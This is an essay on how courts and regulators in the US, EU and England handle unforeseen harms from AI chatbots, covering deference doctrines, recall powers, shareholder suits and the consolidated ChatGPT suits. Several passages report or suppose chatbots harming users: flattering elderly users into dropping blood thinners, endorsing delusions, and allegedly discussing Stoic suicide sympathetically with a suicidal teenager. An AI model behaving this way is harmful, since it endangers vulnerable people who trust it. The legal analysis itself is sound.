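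X would struggle to call the harm unforeseeable, since apps for "undressing" people in photographs had been notorious for years. It restricted the feature before any of these investigations reached a decision, so publicity and the threat of action probably achieved more than any order did. Since then, EU legislators have amended the AI Act to ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, and regulators can rely on it without arguing about the quality of a company's risk assessment.

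### Acting when no rule has been broken

The AI Act's clearest power over AI systems already in use concerns "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or mark students' work. Under Article 79, a national authority that suspects that an AI system is dangerous must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If a high-risk system follows the rules but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 82 says the authority must require the company to remove the risk. The Commission then decides whether the measure was justified.

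Regulators will have little opportunity to use Article 82 for another year. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that amendments to the Act have delayed the main rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products start even later. Article 82 also does not cover an ordinary chatbot unless its use puts it in the high-risk category. For most conversations with a frontier model, the nearest equivalent is the power to request risk reduction under Article 93, which requires a much larger danger.

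The American car safety regulator has long had a similar power. It can order a recall for a safety defect even if the car meets every official standard. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), which concerned truck wheels that broke, a federal appeals court held that the government could prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures, without explaining the engineering fault that caused them. The same approach would suit frontier models, because developers can often count a model's failures well before anyone understands them.

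Powers based on present risk suit unforeseen harm because a regulator can order changes to a product without blaming anyone. The regulator can accept that the developer did everything right at launch and still conclude that the model should not stay in use as it is. Officials then do not have to reconstruct what the staff knew, which is the judgment that hindsight distorts most.

The drawback is that a developer can obey every rule and still lose the right to sell its product, without having been able to predict what would trigger the order. Under the EU's test, a product presents a risk if its potential harm goes "beyond that considered reasonable and acceptable". Suppose again that a chatbot with 500 million users seriously injures one in a million of them a year. Five hundred injuries a year would be alarming for most products, but the risk to each user is small and the benefits may be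 large. Two competent officials could disagree about whether this level of harm is acceptable, and the developer would not know which of them would decide.

Withdrawing a model can also increase harm. If those users all moved to a rival that injured 1.5 in a million, there would be 750 injuries a year instead of 500. (Both rates are invented.) A regulator therefore needs to compare the model with what people would use in its place, which may be an older version or an open model that nobody monitors.

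Vague orders create uncertainty too. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order that told a medical laboratory to make its data security "reasonable", because the order did not say what the company had to do. An order to make a chatbot safe for vulnerable people would have the same flaw. An order would be clearer if it limited how often the model may endorse delusions in tests and set a deadline for meeting that limit.

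Legislators can reduce the uncertainty without removing regulators' power to act. They can require written evidence of a serious danger, limit how long an urgent order lasts, and make officials try a filter or an age limit before ordering a recall. They can also reserve fines for developers that were careless or disobeyed an order. The AI Act already does much of this. Ordering a company to stop once the danger is known is much easier to justify than punishing it for a danger it could not have known about.

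Three proposals in Congress, none of them law as of early December 2026, would let the federal government block dangerous models. According to Transformer, each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations, and would leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so decisions to block a model would depend mainly on judgements about whether it is dangerous. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release.

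The SAFE AI Act would go further than either by placing government evaluators inside AI companies and letting the government require limits on how fast models' capabilities grow. Evaluators who worked there every day might see an odd result before it became an incident, without waiting for the company to decide the result was serious enough to report. But most of the draft's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.

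## How much deference does the original decision-maker get?

A regulator may have to defend its decision in court, whether it orders changes to a model or leaves the model alone. How closely judges review the decision depends on who made it, who is challenging it, and whether the dispute is about law, facts or policy. The same release can therefore get close review in one court and almost none in another.

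The table runs from the most searching review to the least. The order is approximate because judges differ in how strictly they apply the same test.

| Decision | What the court asks |
|---|---|
| A developer's release, when an injured stranger sues | Was the developer careless? |
| A fine under the EU's AI Act | Is the fine right? The court can set its own amount |
| An American regulator's reading of a statute | What does the statute mean? |
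| A regulator's findings and choice of measure | United States: do the evidence and reasons support it? EU: is there a manifest error? England: could a reasonable regulator have decided this? |
| A board's business decision, when shareholders sue | Were the directors informed, honest and rational? |
| A board's oversight of risk, when shareholders sue | Did the directors make any good-faith effort? |
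| An American regulator's refusal to take enforcement action | Usually nothing, because courts will not review it |

### Shareholders and strangers

A jury hearing an injured stranger's claim can find a release careless even if the developer's board debated it for a week. If shareholders sue the directors over the same release, Delaware courts apply the lenient business judgment rule. They presume that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company, unless the shareholders rebut that presumption.

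Directors can lose this protection. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Trans Union's board approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, without seeing a valuation study. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had been grossly negligent in failing to inform themselves. A board that approved a frontier model without asking for any safety results might lose the protection for the same reason. But in 1986 Delaware began letting companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies have done so.

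Directors also have a duty to oversee risk, known as the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 case. They breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or if they have a system and knowingly ignore it. The judge in that case called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

Shareholders have had some success suing directors for failing to oversee a company. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people. The board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it, and the Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholders' claim go ahead. Blue Bell sold only ice cream, and safety is just as central to a company that sells only AI models. But in the *Citigroup* case (2009), a Delaware judge dismissed claims that the bank's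 directors had missed warnings about the mortgage market, because misjudging a business risk is different from failing to oversee the company. Directors who had a working system for hearing about incidents would probably not be liable for a harm that nobody foresaw.

The law treats the two lawsuits differently mainly because shareholders accepted the risk. They share the profits, elect the board and can spread their money across many companies. Suppose a launch has an even chance of gaining $300 million or losing $100 million. It would gain $100 million on average, so most shareholders would want it to go ahead, but directors who had to pay for the losses themselves would refuse. The cyclist hit by a deluded chatbot user did not accept the risk and gets none of the gains.

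Judges also worry about hindsight. In *Joy v. North* (1982), a federal appeals court called litigation after the fact "a most imperfect device" for evaluating business decisions. But hindsight alone cannot explain why courts defer to business decisions, because juries in injury cases have the same problem and no rule tells them to defer.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against the interests of people the company affects. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, so the cyclist would still have to bring an ordinary injury claim.

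### Giving reasons for a decision

American judges set aside a regulator's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", a test from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the federal car safety agency had required new cars to have either airbags or seatbelts that fasten automatically, which it estimated could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. The agency dropped the requirement in 1981, before it took effect. By then, manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent of cars, and owners could easily detach most of them, so the agency said it could no longer predict a significant benefit.

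Under *State Farm*, a decision normally fails if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a result too implausible to attribute to expertise. All nine justices faulted the agency for never considering the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. Lawyers defending the decision argued against airbags in court, but the justices disregarded their reasons because the agency had not given them itself.

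Five justices also rejected what the agency had said about seatbelts. They accepted that a regulator may act, or revoke a rule, when the evidence is uncertain, but said it cannot "merely recite the terms 'substantial uncertainty'". It must explain what evidence it has, how that evidence supports its choice and, usually, why it did not look for more first. The agency had to reconsider. The government then required automatic protection in all new cars, phased in from September 1986, according to a U.S. Department of Justice brief.

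A regulator that left a chatbot in use because the research on delusions was thin would likewise have to set out that research and explain why waiting was better than, for example, an age limit.

### Predictions at the frontiers of science

The same court had been much more lenient eighteen days before *State Farm*, in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told the boards that license nuclear power plants to assume that permanently stored waste would release no radioactivity, although nobody could be sure of that. The court upheld the assumption 8–0. It said that judges must generally be "at [their] most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science" (quoted in Ballotpedia's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc*).

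The two decisions are easier to reconcile than they look. The nuclear commission had disclosed the uncertainty and allowed for it with cautious estimates elsewhere in its analysis, whereas the car safety agency had mostly used uncertainty as a reason to stop.

Elliott (2021) calls the special deference that courts give regulators at the frontiers of science incoherent, because the "frontier" is only a metaphor and nobody can say where it begins. His objection is particularly strong for AI, because almost any prediction about a new frontier model would qualify for this deference, so regulators would get the most lenient review in nearly every case.

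### Who decides what a statute means?

Judges no longer defer to American agencies on questions of law. Under *Chevron* (1984), they had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if the reading was permissible. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's view persuasive, especially if it draws on facts within the agency's expertise, and they still review policy choices and findings of fact deferentially. Bolinder (2026) argues that judges must settle whether an agency had the power to act before asking whether it used that power sensibly.

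In the Rytr case, the commissioners disagreed about when a practice is "likely to cause" injury. A court would decide what those words mean without deferring to either side, but it would defer much more to the commission's finding that a particular chatbot had a particular effect on users.

*National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), a *Harvard Law Review* comment, argues that the Supreme Court has started to exploit the often unclear boundary between law and policy. It criticises *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), in which the justices had to decide how thoroughly a regulator must study a project's effects. The statute required a "detailed" statement. The court said that the meaning of "detailed" was a question of law, but left it mainly to the regulator to judge whether this statement was detailed enough. The comment warns that judges can now choose how much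 to defer, statute by statute, by labelling a question as one of law or policy.

### How far must a regulator trace the effects?

*Seven County* concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. The federal transport board had published more than 3,600 pages on the railway's environmental effects. A lower court still overturned the board's approval because the board had not fully analysed the extra drilling and refining that the railway would make possible. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling and told judges to accept a regulator's choices about the scope and detail of such a study if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness", as quoted in the ABA Journal.

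The court also held that the board did not have to study the drilling and refining, even if they were foreseeable, because they were separate projects and the board had no authority over them. Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (2025) points out that the court borrowed from tort law when it reasoned that a separate project breaks the chain of proximate causation. Paterson (2026), in *After Cumulative Effects*, argues that the decision replaces a test of foreseeability with one of jurisdiction.

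An American AI regulator might cite *Seven County* to avoid studying what other companies build on a model it has examined. If a clinic's chatbot ran on that model and gave dangerous advice, the regulator could call the chatbot a separate project. The comparison would usually be poor, because the environmental statute only requires a study, while a statute on AI safety would presumably require the regulator to prevent harm. Justice Sotomayor and two colleagues agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the board could not lawfully have rejected the railway because of the drilling or refining. A regulator that can restrict a model because of its downstream effects could not rely on that reasoning.

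### Manifest error in the EU

During the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, a Dutch woman, Ms Jippes, wanted to vaccinate her pet sheep and goats (Agence Europe, *European policy to combat foot-and-mouth disease is not contrary to Community law*, 2001). EU law had banned preventive vaccination since the early 1990s, and she argued that the ban was disproportionate. The European Court of Justice upheld it in *Jippes and Others* (2001). When EU legislators have wide discretion, the court looks only for a manifest error, a misuse of powers or a clear excess of power. The ban did not have to be the best policy, as long as it was not "manifestly inappropriate".

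The court also held that the legality of a measure cannot depend on how well it turned out. If legislators had to predict effects that nobody could foresee accurately, judges can fault the prediction only if it looks manifestly wrong on the information available at the time. The English rule in *Roe* similarly bars courts from judging an old accident by later knowledge, but this test is more forgiving because an ordinary mistake is not enough for judges to fault the prediction.

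The judges did check what the legislators had known. In a 1989 study, the European Commission had compared the health effects, costs and trade consequences of vaccination with those of slaughtering infected herds, and had noted that vaccinated animals could still carry the virus. The EU gave emergency vaccination a larger role in 2003, but this did not make the earlier policy unlawful.

Courts can review the Commission's own technical decisions more strictly than this suggests. In *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice said judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything relevant, and whether it can support the conclusion.

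The Pfizer case shows how much evidence a regulator needs before acting on an uncertain danger. In 1998 the EU banned four antibiotics that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. Scientists feared that bacteria would become resistant and spread to people, but nobody had proved the link. The EU's scientific committee thought the evidence against one of the four, virginiamycin, was insufficient. Pfizer, its only producer, challenged the ban.

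In 2002, Pfizer lost its court challenge to a ban on antibiotic additives. According to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), authorities may act before a danger is certain, but not on "mere conjecture", and they may not insist on zero risk. They must first get as thorough a scientific assessment as the urgency allows. They can then depart from the scientists' advice if they have examined it carefully and impartially, because politicians are responsible for deciding how much risk is acceptable.

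In a companion case, the court upheld the ban on another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, although the committee had not given an opinion on it, because enough was known about related drugs to justify treating the whole class alike. By the same reasoning, if several models trained in a similar way had encouraged delusions, the Commission could act on another such model before anyone reported a case. It would need evidence that the training method was responsible.

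Precaution can also limit how long a regulator leaves a product in use while studying it. PAN Europe's *Lessons from recent EU verdicts on pesticides* (2026), a campaign group's letter, describes a judgment that a pesticide's approval can be extended only for as long as the scientific evaluation requires. The comparison is loose because frontier models need no approval that could expire, but the judgment would support a complaint about an evaluation that never ended.

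The Court of Justice can review fines with less deference, because the AI Act gives it "unlimited jurisdiction" over them, as the European Commission's *Article 101* page shows. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine without first finding a manifest error.

### One decision, two challengers

Suppose a regulator examines a chatbot in March, finds nothing seriously wrong and lets it stay on the market. By June, 40 elderly users have stopped taking blood thinners after long conversations in which the chatbot praised their independence, and several have had strokes. Nobody had thought to test for this. The regulator gives the developer 30 days to add a safeguard, while leaving the chatbot in use. One of the users who had a stroke says the regulator should have withdrawn the chatbot, but the developer says 40 cases prove nothing.

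No American agency has such a power now. If Congress let one order "measures necessary to prevent unreasonable risks to health", judges hearing the developer's challenge would decide for themselves, mainly from the statute, whether those words cover advice that a user chose to follow. They would then ask whether the evidence could support a link between the chatbot and the strokes, based on the complaints, conversations, medical records and test results that the regulator had seen. Finally, they would read the regulator's written reasons for choosing a safeguard over a warning and for allowing 30 days. The developer should have sent its own data to the regulator before the order, because judges normally disregard evidence that the regulator never had. Even if the developer won, the regulator could often issue the same order again with better reasons.

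A court might not hear the teacher's case. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing lethal injection wanted the federal drug regulator to act against the use of the drugs. The Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review a refusal to take enforcement action, because agencies have to choose how to spend their resources. The teacher would need to show that the statute specified when the regulator must act. He would also have to show that withdrawing the model would help him. That is difficult if he has stopped using it, so a current user would be a better plaintiff. If the judges did hear the case, they would ask whether the regulator had considered withdrawal and why it had rejected it, and a decision that never mentioned withdrawal would have the same flaw as the airbag decision.

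Neither of them could use the strokes in June to prove that the March decision was unreasonable, because the judges would look at the information the regulator had in March.

In the EU, the Commission would ask the developer to reduce a systemic risk, assuming the harm was widespread enough to count as one. The developer could probably challenge the request in the General Court, though nobody has tested this yet. The judges would interpret "serious and substantiated concern" for themselves. They would then check the evaluation report, the developer's replies and any scientific advice for a manifest error, and ask whether a milder measure would have worked.

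If the developer ignored the request and the Commission fined it €10 million, the judges could reduce the fine to €4 million or raise it to €12 million. They would need evidence about how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

The teacher would probably fail in the EU courts too. A private person can usually challenge a decision addressed to someone else only if it concerns them directly and individually, and the teacher is one of millions of users. The European Court of Justice notes that the Treaty of Lisbon relaxed this rule for some regulatory acts, but those are general measures, not requests to one company.

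An English court would be more likely to hear the challenge, because English rules on who may bring one are fairly generous. But it would ask only whether there was a serious gap in the reasoning, or whether the decision was so unreasonable that no reasonable regulator could have made it, a test from the *Wednesbury* case (1948).

In all three places the teacher could still sue the developer for his injury, and the regulator's clearance in March would not normally settle that case. The results could differ without contradicting each other. The regulator may have acted reasonably in clearing the model on the documents it had, while the developer was careless because its staff had seen a warning sign and not passed it on. The developer's directors might still not be liable in a shareholder suit if they had a proper reporting system.

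### Should judges defer to AI regulators?

One argument for deference is expertise. A judge who hears one AI case in a career is unlikely to predict a model's behaviour better than officials who test models every week. But knowing how often a chatbot encourages delusions does not settle how many cases are acceptable. Officials also may not have used their expertise, and *State Farm* quotes an earlier warning that, without strict requirements, expertise "can become a monster which rules with no practical limits".

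Regulators can lose even when courts defer to them. A 2008 study by Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein, cited in the *Harvard Law Review* comment, found that courts upheld about 64 per cent of decisions by the federal environmental and labour agencies. The rate was about the same whether judges were reviewing the agency's reasoning or, in the *Chevron* era, its reading of a statute.

Regulators are also more accountable to voters than judges are. In his partial dissent in *State Farm*, which Pierce (2026) discusses, Justice Rehnquist thought that a new administration could reasonably reassess the costs and benefits of a rule. But this can produce constant reversals. The American government had imposed its requirement for automatic crash protection, amended it, dropped it, restored it and dropped it again, over about 60 official notices. A new government that must give reasons can still change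 policy, but it has to address the evidence for the old one.

Critics of deference worry about capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is normal. A captured AI regulator would tend to accept developers' assurances, and lenient judges would let it. But stricter review might make things worse, because developers can nearly always challenge an order, while victims often cannot challenge a refusal to act. Judges would then mostly strike down regulation that companies disliked. Letting more victims bring challenges would be a better remedy for capture than reducing deference for everyone.

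Dependence on developers' data is a harder problem. If a company gives the regulator a misleading summary of its tests, the decision may look reasonable on the record, and a court that sees only that record will uphold it. The Court of Justice considered a similar complaint in *Blaise* (2019), after French activists on trial for damaging containers of weedkiller argued that EU law relied too heavily on manufacturers' studies. The court upheld the law, partly because officials must also consider the best independent research and must not always give the manufacturer's studies more weight. *Fact or Fiction* criticises the judgment for testing the system only in general terms.

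There is much less independent research on a new frontier model than on an old weedkiller, so judges could reasonably defer more when a regulator's staff have tested the model themselves, as the AI Office can, and less when they have relied on the developer's summary. This would also give regulators a reason to use their inspection powers before a case reaches court.

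## What do individual cases reveal that general rules miss, and the reverse?

Courts start from a single dispute and may draw a general principle from it, while rule-makers start from the principle. A suit over the death of a Lebanese teenager shows why this difference matters.

Mathias Habib was fifteen and had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about his faith. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) summarises his father's allegation that ChatGPT began to act as his philosophy mentor after he mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius. When Mathias later asked it whether he should kill himself, it allegedly did not end the conversation, and it described ancient figures such as Seneca as dying in "classic Stoic fashion". Mathias died in April 2026.

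An official writing safety tests for chatbots would certainly have included questions about suicide and probably some romantic role-play, but would have been much less likely to think of testing a long, courteous discussion of the Stoics.

### What a court can learn from one dispute

Mathias's father could go to court over this harm whether or not anyone had predicted it, because under the common law, the law that judges build up through their decisions, judges decide the case first and work out the principle afterwards. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1870 that this was a merit of the common law.

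A lawsuit also gives the father a hearing. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought adjudication was distinctive because people take part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments to someone who has to decide on them. The father can comment on a draft regulation, but the regulator does not have to reach any conclusion about his son. If he sues, he can also use discovery to demand OpenAI's test results and internal messages, which he could not do by campaigning for a new statute.

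A court can also put off large questions. The judge in *Garcia* let most of the claims against Character.AI go ahead without deciding whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. A legislator drafting a statute on chatbots would have had to take a position on that question or risk a court striking the statute down.

### When the case in court is untypical

Schauer (2006), in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, disputes Holmes's claim that deciding a real case first leads to better law. A judge who announces a principle is also deciding many future cases, so she has to imagine what they will be like. Schauer thinks the case in front of her will distort that picture, because people judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind (the availability heuristic). For example, someone buying insurance a week after a hurricane will overestimate the chance of another in the next ten years.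 Holmes warned that "great cases like hard cases make bad law", and Schauer suspects that ordinary cases do too.

A judge who had read Mathias's conversations might hold that a chatbot must not discuss death sympathetically with a child. That rule could have helped Mathias, but it would also stop the chatbot from helping a pupil with an essay on Seneca or talking to a girl whose grandmother has just died.

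The cases that reach a judgment are also unrepresentative. A rule that gives the right answer 99 per cent of the time will mostly produce lawsuits from the other 1 per cent, so judges may keep amending a rule that works. Parties also tend to settle when the law is clear, even if it is wrong, which leaves the bad rule in place. Lawsuits over chatbots also leave out people the chatbots helped, because a user whom a chatbot has talked out of suicide has no reason to sue.

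Schauer recommends that judges decide on narrow grounds and wait for more cases before announcing a general rule. He does not conclude that legislatures make better law.

Sherwin (2006), in *Judges as Rulemakers*, accepts most of this but thinks the common law has its own correctives. Judges look for similar facts in earlier decisions, so they have more than one case in mind. She admits that following precedent can also preserve a bad rule, and suggests that courts should treat a rule as binding only after judges have endorsed it in a good number of decisions.

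Her reply is weaker for AI than for older subjects because there are so few decisions to study. When several plaintiffs asked a California court in November 2025 to coordinate their suits against OpenAI, their lawyers cited "a paucity of appellate authority" on harm from chatbots. For now, judges have to draw comparisons from cases about mushroom encyclopedias and social media.

### Thirty-three suits before one judge

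The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, granted the plaintiffs' request, coordinating twelve suits as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases and pausing them until a judge could take charge of them all. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raine family and another plaintiff, First County Bank, opposed it. The Raines had sued first, months before most of the others, and coordination meant they had to wait for the later cases. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes the order as the point at which isolated complaints became large-scale product litigation.

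Judge Ethan Schulman, who now oversees the cases, appointed four lead lawyers, a liaison lawyer and a six-member committee for the plaintiffs on 4 August and warned them to work together without undue delay, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits, including one by the Habibs, whom it represents. By 1 December there were 33 suits, and no trial date had become public, more than fifteen months after the Raines sued.

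Each family keeps its own claim, but Schulman can decide shared questions once. The most important may be whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. He can also supervise a single exchange of documents and pick a few claims for early trial. Whether ChatGPT caused a particular death will still depend on evidence about that person. If somebody appeals, California's Court of Appeal can publish a decision that binds trial judges across the state, which would begin to ease the shortage of precedent.

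A judge who has 33 sets of conversations is less likely to mistake an odd case for a typical one, which answers part of Schauer's objection. But all 33 come from people who say ChatGPT did harm, out of hundreds of millions of users, so they show far more about how the chatbot fails than about how often it fails.

The claims also differ in ways that matter. In April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to pause a related suit about a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). He thought the state cases would not resolve all the claims, partly because violence towards another person and suicide are different harms. OpenAI may have had much more warning of one than of the other.

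### What each method hides

Rachlinski (2006), in *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking*, argues that neither deciding individual cases nor writing general rules is the better way to make law overall, because each draws attention to some things and away from others. He made a similar comparison in a 2005 article about government agencies, which can use both methods.

He agrees with Schauer that individual cases give too much prominence to details. In one experiment, people read about a pilot who survived a plane crash in the Yukon but died while walking to safety. They favoured more compensation if he had walked 99 miles than if he had walked one, presumably because he came so close to surviving. No legislature would write a statute that made compensation depend on that distance.

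Judging one case at a time also distorts people's sense of scale. In another study, people who judged only an outrageous fraud awarded higher punitive damages than people who judged only a serious injury from a dangerous product. People who judged both cases awarded more for the injury. A jury hearing a case about a chatbot that deceived an investor will not usually also hear one about a chatbot that injured a child.

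Rachlinski's example of an airline safety device resembles the question of whether a developer should have added a safeguard. A regulator deciding whether to require the device and a court deciding whether the airline was careless to leave it out would hear much the same evidence about costs and benefits. The court would also hear the victim's family describe their loss and know that the plane had crashed, so sympathy and hindsight bias would both make it more likely to find the airline careless.

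Trials also focus attention on blame. The plaintiffs in San Francisco are suing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as the company. According to psychological research that Rachlinski cites, people attribute too much of others' behavior to character and too little to circumstances. If OpenAI hurried a release because a competitor was about to launch, a verdict against Altman would leave that pressure in place, whereas a minimum testing period for every developer would address it directly.

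Legislators often fail to foresee how people will use the laws they write. Congress passed the RICO statute to fight the mafia, and lawyers have since used it against tobacco companies and anti-abortion protesters. Legislators can just as easily write a law too narrowly. A statute limited to companion apps would not have covered Mathias, who had started using ChatGPT for his homework.

Rachlinski also thinks judges are more likely to arrive at simple rules. Under Florida's *McCain* test, anyone who creates a foreseeable zone of risk owes a duty to the people in it. That rule is far shorter than the EU's AI Act, which has 113 articles, but it leaves the parties much more to argue about.

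Striking cases influence rule-makers too. In *The Trouble with Cases* (2009), Schauer and the economist Richard Zeckhauser argue that legislators and regulators increasingly act just after a notorious event, which may be no more typical than a lawsuit. The EU banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent after the outcry over Grok, and that case fairly represented the wider problem. A ban on discussing philosophy with teenagers, passed in the month after Mathias's death, would have been a poor rule. Still, a legislature can commission research on all users before it acts, while a court has to decide the case it has.

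### Problems with too many connected parts

Fuller thought some problems were unsuitable for courts, however good the judge. *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978) calls them "polycentric" and compares them to a spider's web, in which pulling one strand changes the tension in all the others. In one of its examples, a collector left her paintings to two museums in equal shares without saying which museum should get which painting. Whether a museum should get the Renoir depends on whether it is getting the Cézanne, so nobody can allocate the paintings one at a time.

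Suppose that a family asks a court to make a chatbot refuse more often when teenagers talk about death. Teenagers have 2 million such conversations a week with it, about books, history, religion and themselves, and 200 of them are dangerous. A stricter filter would stop 80 per cent of the dangerous conversations and, by mistake, 3 per cent of the rest. (All the figures are invented.) It would stop

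0.80 × 200 = 160 dangerous conversations

and

0.03 × 1,999,800 ≈ 60,000 harmless ones.

The filter blocks 60,000 harmless conversations, or 375 for each dangerous one. That may well be justified if the people affected only lose help with an essay. It looks worse if many of them are grieving, or if they move to another company's chatbot that has no filter. Engineers could reduce the mistakes by sending doubtful conversations to human reviewers, but then strangers would read teenagers' private thoughts. Training a model to refuse on one subject can also make it refuse on related ones. Each adjustment affects whether the others are justified, but the court will hear from only one family and one company.

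Fuller accepted that almost every dispute is polycentric to some degree. In a chatbot case, the remedy matters a good deal. If the family asks only for money, the court has to decide whether the developer was careless and whether that carelessness led to the death. The developer, which has the data to choose, then decides whether to change the filter, add reviewers or do something else. If the family asks for a redesign, the judge has to make those choices.

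### Blocking one account

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and disobeying one is contempt of court. Before trial, a federal judge will normally grant one only if it would be in the public interest and the plaintiff is likely to win, would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, and has more to lose than the other side. California judges weigh similar factors.

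The April 2026 order that kept an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account blocked was a good use of adjudication. The danger his former girlfriend described was urgent and concerned one man, and the order affected no other user. If she turned out to be wrong, the judge could lift the block, and the man would have temporarily lost access to one chatbot.

A general rule would have worked badly here. If developers had to block anyone accused of stalking by a former partner, stalkers would accuse their victims to get them blocked. Someone has to read the messages and hear both accounts to determine who is stalking whom.

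The order also had a weakness, since a blocked user can open another account. Edelson PC (2026), a law firm that represents plaintiffs against AI companies, describes complaints alleging that a mass shooter opened a new account after being blocked and continued the same conversations while OpenAI did nothing. A judge can order the company to look for new accounts belonging to one man, but a general rule should set how every developer detects banned users who return, because the method would have to work for millions of accounts and would affect the privacy of all of them.

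### Stopping the whole industry

On 12 November 2026 a coalition of online safety and consumer groups, including Public Citizen, sued five leading AI companies to halt further development (LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026)). Claims Journal reported that the groups rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* had already reported that lawyers were sceptical about suing to prevent an AI disaster.

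The groups must first show they are entitled to sue. Under the Californian law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The California Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in 2023, when it held that a doctors' association could count staff time spent responding to an insurer's policy. A federal judge would also require a concrete injury that was already happening or imminent. California's judges can refuse an injunction under this law if it would require them to settle complex economic policy that a legislature or an agency could handle better.

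Fuller's objection applies to this suit more than to almost any other. Stopping five companies would affect their customers, their competitors abroad, the hospitals and laboratories that use their models, and anyone a better model might have helped or hurt. Most of these people would have no say in court. The order would not bind developers the groups had not sued, so the judge would have to guess whether the most dangerous work would stop or move to them. She would also have to define "further development" precisely enough for an engineer to know which experiments would be contempt of court.

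A suit to prevent a catastrophe also lacks most of the usual advantages of adjudication. The court has no record of the catastrophe to examine, because it hasn't happened.

In the groups' favour, a court that waits for a catastrophe will act too late, and damages cannot compensate the people killed. Courts do sometimes stop very large projects. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court halted a nearly finished dam to save the snail darter, a small fish. But the justices held that Congress had already chosen, in the Endangered Species Act, to protect such species whatever the cost. No legislature has made a comparable choice about frontier AI, and a general ban on unfair business practices is a weak substitute. Congress later exempted the dam, which suggests that a decision of this size is likely to end up with Congress anyway.

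The suit could still be useful if it reached discovery, because the companies would have to produce evidence about the dangers their leaders describe. No judge was known to have ruled on it by early December.

### When is a rule worth writing?

Louis Kaplow compared the costs of rules and standards in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). In his terms, a rule, such as a speed limit, settles what the law requires before people act. A standard, such as "take reasonable care", leaves much of that to whoever decides the case afterwards. Rules cost more to write because somebody has to do the research first, while standards cost more to apply because the parties have to repeat the research in each case.

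Suppose that a rule on how chatbots must respond to suicidal users costs $3 million to write and $20,000 to apply in each case, while a standard costs $200,000 to write and $300,000 to apply. (These figures are invented.) The two cost the same in total when the number of cases, *n*, satisfies

$3,000,000 + $20,000*n* = $200,000 + $300,000*n*,

which gives *n* = 10. With 33 cases like those in San Francisco, the rule would cost $3.66 million and the standard $10.1 million. With three cases, the standard would be much cheaper.

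Kaplow also counted the cost of finding out what the law requires for people who want to obey it. Every developer that releases a chatbot has to find this out, even if nobody ever sues it, which further strengthens the case for rules.

The calculation assumes that the cases resemble each other. Thirty-three suits about suicidal users might justify a rule about suicidal users, but a harm that nobody foresaw begins with a single case, and courts can apply a standard to it immediately. If the first decision spells out what reasonable care required, the standard becomes something like a rule, and the next case costs less. Schauer would warn that the first case may not be typical of those that follow.

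It also assumes the rule lasts. Suppose chatbots change so much that officials must rewrite the rule every six months, and six cases arise in that time. Each version would then cost $3.12 million in all, while applying the existing standard to the same six cases would cost $1.8 million.

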